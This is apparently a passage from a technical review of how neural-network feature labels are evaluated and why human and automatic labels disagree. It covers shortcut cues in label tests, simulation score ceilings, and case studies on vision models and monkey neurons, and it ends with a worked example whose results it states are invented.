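The software that built the test used different rules to mark the two kinds of snippet. Snippets that activated the feature had an average of 1.9 marks, and the others had 3.6. A rule that counts marks and ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models scored 0.838. The rule must be given the number of marks in non-activating snippets, but a version that estimates this number from the unlabelled snippets still reached 0.905.

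A score of 0.838 can't count as evidence that a label is good when a rule that doesn't use the label scores higher. The language models may not have exploited the number of marks, though, since the accuracy of one of them barely changed when Chen rebuilt the test so that the number revealed nothing. Chen also doesn't show that any published ranking of features is wrong.

Another giveaway affects simulation. OpenAI's test sets, like those of Chiaburu and colleagues, combine examples that activate the feature strongly with random ones. Chen calculated the score for a prediction that gives every word in a passage the passage's true average activation. This prediction knows nothing about which words matter, but it averaged 0.288 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. In general, the highest score available without any such knowledge is

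$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of activations between passages}}{\text{total variance of activations}}}.$$

Chen tested only language models, but the formula also applies to patches in images. Suppose a latent's activations average 4 on the patches of five top images, with a standard deviation of 2 within each image, and are 0 throughout five random images. The variance between images is 4 and the total variance is 6, so $\eta$ is 0.82. A simulator that recognised the top images and gave every patch in them the same value would score 0.82 without knowing where in the image the latent fires. Some of that score is deserved, because a good label should help to identify the right images. But the score doesn't show how much the label helps to identify the right patches within them. The comparison of 14 images in the survey avoids this problem because it scores each image separately.

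Chen's most useful check gives the simulator a label from another feature. On text chosen to remove the position cue, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so a machine judge can make use of a label. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the patch captions instead, which lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01. This shows that the predictions depend on what each patch contains, but not how much they depend on the label. Many of their labels use the same generic words, so a label from another latent might sometimes work nearly as well. If the vegetation latent still scored close to its original 0.76 with such a label, that score would be poor evidence that "green vegetation" is right.

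## Why human and automatic labels disagree

One unit in the vision transformer DINO has two very different labels. A person who saw the image regions that activate it most strongly wrote "the crowd", and MILAN generated "Athletes". The labels alone don't show which is better, or whether the unit responds to something neither mentions.

Human and automatic labels for the same feature may disagree because one names the wrong kind of thing, gives a different level of detail, is based on different evidence or covers only part of the feature. Differences in vocabulary and effort can also lead to different labels, and some features may be hard for anyone to put into words. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by testing the feature on images that fit one label but not the other.

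### Naming objects instead of materials, colours and shapes

Two of the SeLa clusters that Laina and colleagues examined contain images that look alike but show different things. The researchers suggest "felt material" for the cluster their captioning program labeled "tennis ball", and "black circle" for the one it labeled "cup of coffee".

The program can only choose among captions of single images, and its captioner was trained on captions that rarely mention textures or patterns. For example, if no caption mentions felt fabric, the program names the most prominent object instead.

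MILAN learned from people's descriptions of image regions, which included words for colour and texture. Hernandez and colleagues report in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that adjectives made up 24% of the words for the first layer of one AlexNet and 10% for the fifth. MILAN still makes mistakes, such as writing "Grass" for a unit that a person had described as "green animals and plants".

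People also name objects. Three workers described another AlexNet unit as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The last describes a shape that whiskers and flowers could share.

These features matter for the network's accuracy. When Hernandez and colleagues switched off neurons in a ResNet-18, accuracy fell faster if they started with the neurons whose MILAN labels had the most adjectives than if they switched off neurons at random.

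Newer models also tend to name objects. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe what neurons in monkey visual cortex respond to. To counter this, they told it to write phrases such as "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye".

A researcher can check for this cause by testing the network on images that show only the object or only the property, such as a mug of coffee photographed from the side, with no black circle visible, and a vinyl record. If the network puts the record in the cluster and leaves out the mug, "black circle" is the better label.

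### Different levels of detail

The automatic captioner produced only 2,136 distinct captions for the 3,000 SeLa clusters and 2,070 for the 3,000 MoCo clusters. Laina and colleagues found that 27 SeLa clusters and 36 MoCo clusters had the caption "biological species perched on a branch". Another 18 SeLa clusters shared "a dog in a dog". The phrase "biological species" probably comes from the captioner's training data, whose makers had replaced specific names with more general terms.

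Someone who knows birds might name the species in one of those 27 clusters. That detail would barely raise the score on the describability test, because only 0.9% of random wrong answers come from the other 26 clusters.

However, a more detailed label isn't always better. Most clusters with these common captions mix several ImageNet categories. Dogs in the same cluster tend to have similar fur, colour, surroundings, activity or pose, whatever their breed, so "dogs playing in the grass" could be more accurate than an expert's breed name.

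Psychologists have found that people name things at a default level of detail, called the basic level. Most people who see a dog say "dog" rather than "animal" or the name of the breed, though experts tend to be more specific. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two models for the same tendency by having each describe the main subject of 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level word in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When told to answer as experts on the subject, the models used it less often, in 54% and 49% of answers.

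This measure is crude, because an answer without the expected word could be more specific, more general or wrong. But if people and models share this default, both could write "dog" for a feature that fires on only one breed, and their labels would agree even though both were too broad.

When one label is a more specific version of the other, as with "dog" and "sleeping dog", images that fit only the broader label help show which is more accurate. Here, those are pictures of awake dogs. If they activate the feature as strongly as sleeping dogs do, "sleeping dog" is too narrow, and if they don't activate it, "dog" is too broad.

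The test doesn't work if a label is so vague that nobody can tell which images fit it. For example, MILAN generated the label "Similar color patterns" for a unit that a person had labeled "sea life". Hernandez and colleagues attribute such labels to concepts missing from MILAN's training data.

### Different evidence

For the DINO unit, the highlighted regions showed the crowd, and MILAN described what surrounded it. MILAN can do this because it runs the whole image through a classifier before applying the mask to the classifier's internal activations. By then, the activations inside the mask contain information about nearby parts of the picture. The workers could also see the surroundings but had to leave them out of their descriptions.

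The person isn't necessarily right, though, because the highlighted region may not be what activates the feature. In a vision transformer, each patch takes in information from all the others, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found SAE latents in a CLIP transformer that were most active on patches that didn't show what triggered them. In one image, a latent they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, so someone who saw only that patch might have labelled the latent "floor". The researchers traced the activation back through the network with a method that divides credit for it among the input patches, and much of the credit went to spilled pills. According to them, the latent fires only when spilled pills appear together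 with a frowning face.

To check the method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added the original patches back one at a time. Adding the patches with the most credit first restored the latents' activations faster than adding the most active patches first. This supports their account, although a mostly blank image is unlike the network's usual inputs.

The researchers also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer for mismatches between the active patches and the credited patches. Mismatches were rare in early layers but reached about 14% in layer 22. With only 100 latents, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, and the researchers judged the mismatches by eye. Highlighted regions are therefore usually good evidence, but a label for a late-layer feature needs an extra check.

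The sample of probing images can also change an automatic label. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) made 100 versions of a probing dataset by drawing images from it at random with replacement, then relabelled neurons in ResNet-50 using each version. Network Dissection's labels were fairly stable, while CLIP-Dissect's varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

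Labels for rare concepts are the most likely to change. For AUC, the score that INVERT uses, Yan and colleagues give this margin of error:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true error is larger than the margin. With 50,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.02 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.19 for a concept in 0.1% of images. Typical errors are smaller because the formula gives a worst-case limit, but two rare concepts with similar scores could still easily swap ranks in a new sample.

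It therefore makes sense to check whether a program's labels are consistent before asking why they differ from a person's. But resampling only reuses images already in the probing dataset. If that dataset has no empty spiderwebs, a spiderweb feature could get the label "spider" in all 100 resamples.

### Labels that cover part of a polysemantic feature

MILAN's label for the neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. If a person had labeled the same neuron only "cupcakes", the two labels would have had nothing in common, though each would have correctly described part of the feature. In such cases, images that fit either label activate the feature, and a label that joins the two with "or" predicts the activations better than either alone.

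An automatic label can differ from a human description for several reasons at once. A person described one AlexNet unit as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN labelled it "Noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues explain that MILAN had mistaken brass instruments for noodles. The person's list may describe a polysemantic unit, or a single colour pattern that occurs on many things. MILAN's label may therefore misidentify an object, omit part of the feature and name an object instead of a colour.

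*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes an automatic check for polysemantic features. It splits a feature's exemplar images into two groups by their vectors in a CLIP-type model, then adds up the vectors in each group. The score is essentially one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. For example, if one group showed dog faces and the other cupcakes, and their sums had a similarity of 0.4, the score would be 0.6. If both groups showed dog faces, the similarity might be 0.95 and the score 0.05.

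A feature for black circles could also get a high score, because coffee cups and vinyl records are semantically different even when both show a black circle. A camera lens seen from the front can help distinguish this feature from one that responds only to coffee cups and records, since only the black-circle feature should respond to the lens.

Ambiguous class names can also make a unit look more polysemantic than it is. Hernandez and colleagues studied a unit whose MILAN label mentioned both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the network predicted "amphibian", which they took to be an animal. But ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, so the prediction wasn't so strange. The unit also affects predictions of hermit crabs and may well be polysemantic, but the result with the pasted vehicle is poor evidence of it.

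### Wording, effort and expertise

Some disagreements are only about wording. For one DINO unit, a person wrote "hands of a person" and MILAN wrote "Human hands". Others may come from haste, since the workers who wrote the MILANNOTATIONS descriptions typically spent about 30 seconds on each. Differences in expertise are harder to recognise, because a non-expert may see the right pattern but not know its name.

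Dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lighted magnifying lens, has a large specialist vocabulary. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) had 20 experts mark which of 31 structures they saw in 248 images, with five experts per image. Agreement was poor to moderate for all but seven structures, so even experts would often have labeled the same image differently.

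The researchers then grouped the structures into broader categories and kept the six that were suitable for a crowd study. Users of a smartphone app completed a tutorial and said whether each category was present. The analysis included only users who got at least 83% of the check images right. Dermatologists did the same task. The table shows the median agreement between pairs of people, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column compares crowd members with the dermatologists' majority answer.

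| Category | Experts, 31 terms grouped afterwards | Crowd, six terms | Dermatologists, six terms | Crowd and dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

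The crowd's answers matched the dermatologists' well when the task used broad terms and included a tutorial. This suggests that much of the gap between experts and non-experts comes from vocabulary rather than what they can see. But half of the 190 users who gave their occupation were doctors or medical students, so this was not a typical crowd.

The users also acted only as judges. Someone who can recognise a pigment network after a tutorial might still write "brown lines" when asked to label a feature from scratch.

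Models can also lack the vocabulary. When Bouanani and colleagues labelled SAE latents from a skin-image model, the vision-language models they had used for everyday photographs tended to produce generic, non-medical labels, so they switched to GPT-5.2. Even then, several methods labelled one latent "trichoscopic close-up", a technique for photographing hair and scalp. Similar images that barely activated the latent were taken with the same technique, so the technique can't be what the latent responds to. The researchers' own method, which compares images that activate the latent with similar ones that barely do, produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks".

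A judge who doesn't know what longitudinal nail streaks are might reject that label even if it is correct. To check for this, researchers can show the judge a few pictures of nail streaks from another source and repeat the test. If the score rises sharply, the problem was the judge's vocabulary. If the judge understands two labels and they apply to the same images, the labels differ only in wording.

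### Features that are hard to put into words

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, notes that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words. A feature that represents such a concept would have high coherence but low describability, no matter who wrote the label. Repeated failures to label a feature can't prove that it is indescribable, because someone may still find the right words.

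In the largest test of this idea covered here, Lad and colleagues studied 438 monkey neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. V1 neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges at a particular angle, and V4 neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The researchers worked with digital twins, networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image.

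For each neuron, the digital twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Gemini captioned the top 15 and used the captions to describe what excites the neuron. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it also captioned the bottom 15 and used those captions to describe what suppresses the neuron. An image generator then drew pictures from each description, and a search adjusted their rotation, size and position.

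A description passed if the best picture's predicted response was in the top 5% of responses to natural images, or in the bottom 5% for suppression. The table shows the percentage of neurons whose descriptions passed, and the percentage that reached the same level when the researchers applied the search to random images.

| Area | Description | From the description | From random images |
|---|---|---|---|
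| V4 | What excites the neuron | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | What suppresses the neuron | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1 | What excites the neuron | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | What suppresses the neuron | 56.6 | 23.5 |

Nearly all the descriptions passed, except those of suppression in V1. The standard is fairly loose because the top 5% contains 60,000 pictures and only the best generated picture counts. But more than 80% of the neurons in each area also reached the top 1%.

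Lad and colleagues can only speculate about why suppression in V1 is harder to describe. Many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, too many for one description to cover. Language and image generators may also be too imprecise about angles and spacing. Imprecision alone is a weak explanation, because it would also affect descriptions of what excites V1 neurons, and those almost always passed.

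The researchers also measured how much information about the neurons was lost in the descriptions. For each pair of neurons, they calculated how similar the neurons' activity was, then how similar the vectors for their top images or descriptions were. In V4, the correlation with similarity in activity was 0.52 for the images, but only 0.36 for the descriptions and 0.43 for pictures made from the descriptions. In V1, it was 0.62 for the images, 0.23 for the descriptions and 0.34 for the pictures made from them.

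Generating images from the text therefore recovered some of the information that seemed lost. The image generator's only information about a neuron came from the text, so the text must have contained details that its vectors didn't capture well. Scores that compare labels as text may underestimate the labels' quality for the same reason.

These results are encouraging for labels in general, but they don't show that a short label is enough. The descriptions were detailed, covering colour, size, position and what could vary without affecting the response. The tests used digital twins, not live animals. The researchers also excluded neurons whose responses the twins predicted poorly, which left only 52% of the recorded V4 neurons. The excluded neurons may be harder to describe.

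### Diagnosing one disagreement

This example works through a disagreement over the DINO unit labeled "the crowd" and "Athletes." The labels are real, but the results below are invented.

The first step is to test whether the unit is coherent. If people who have seen its top images can only guess which new image belongs with them, a short label is unlikely to help. The unit may be polysemantic, so the next step is to split the top images into groups and test each group separately. If people instead score, say, 96% with random wrong answers and 88% with similar ones, the unit responds to something they can recognise, and it is worth comparing the labels.

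A researcher can compare the human and automatic labels by giving both to the same judge. Suppose 95 of the top 100 images show a crowd and 90 show athletes. With random wrong answers, the expected scores are about 97% for "the crowd" and 93% for "Athletes", which are too close to clearly favor either label. The researcher therefore looks for pictures that fit only one label, such as a concert audience or a runner alone on a track.

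If the audience activates the unit and the runner doesn't, the crowd is enough to drive the unit without athletes, so MILAN did describe the context. In that case, readers given "the crowd" still score about 97% when the wrong answers show lone athletes, while readers given "Athletes" drop to 45%. If the unit instead fired only when a crowd and athletes appeared together, both labels would be incomplete, as "spilled pills" would be for the "Despair" latent.

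The unit's weaker activations suggest a third label. The unit is active on 500 of 10,000 images. Of the 400 images ranked below the top 100, fewer than half show a crowd, and many of the others show flower beds, market stalls or pebble beaches. For simplicity, the correlation scores in the table treat the unit as either active or inactive.

| Label | Fits in the top 100 | Fits in the next 400 | Fits among the 9,500 inactive | Correlation score |
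|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Athletes" | 90 | 40 | 370 | 0.22 |
| "the crowd" | 95 | 180 | 25 | 0.70 |
| "many small things packed close together" | 98 | 382 | 120 | 0.87 |

The person's label is much better than MILAN's, but both name an object, while the unit responds to a texture. Because the third label came from these same images, the researcher should test it on new ones. The most useful errors to look for would be pictures of tightly packed things that don't activate the unit, since 120 of those are still unexplained.
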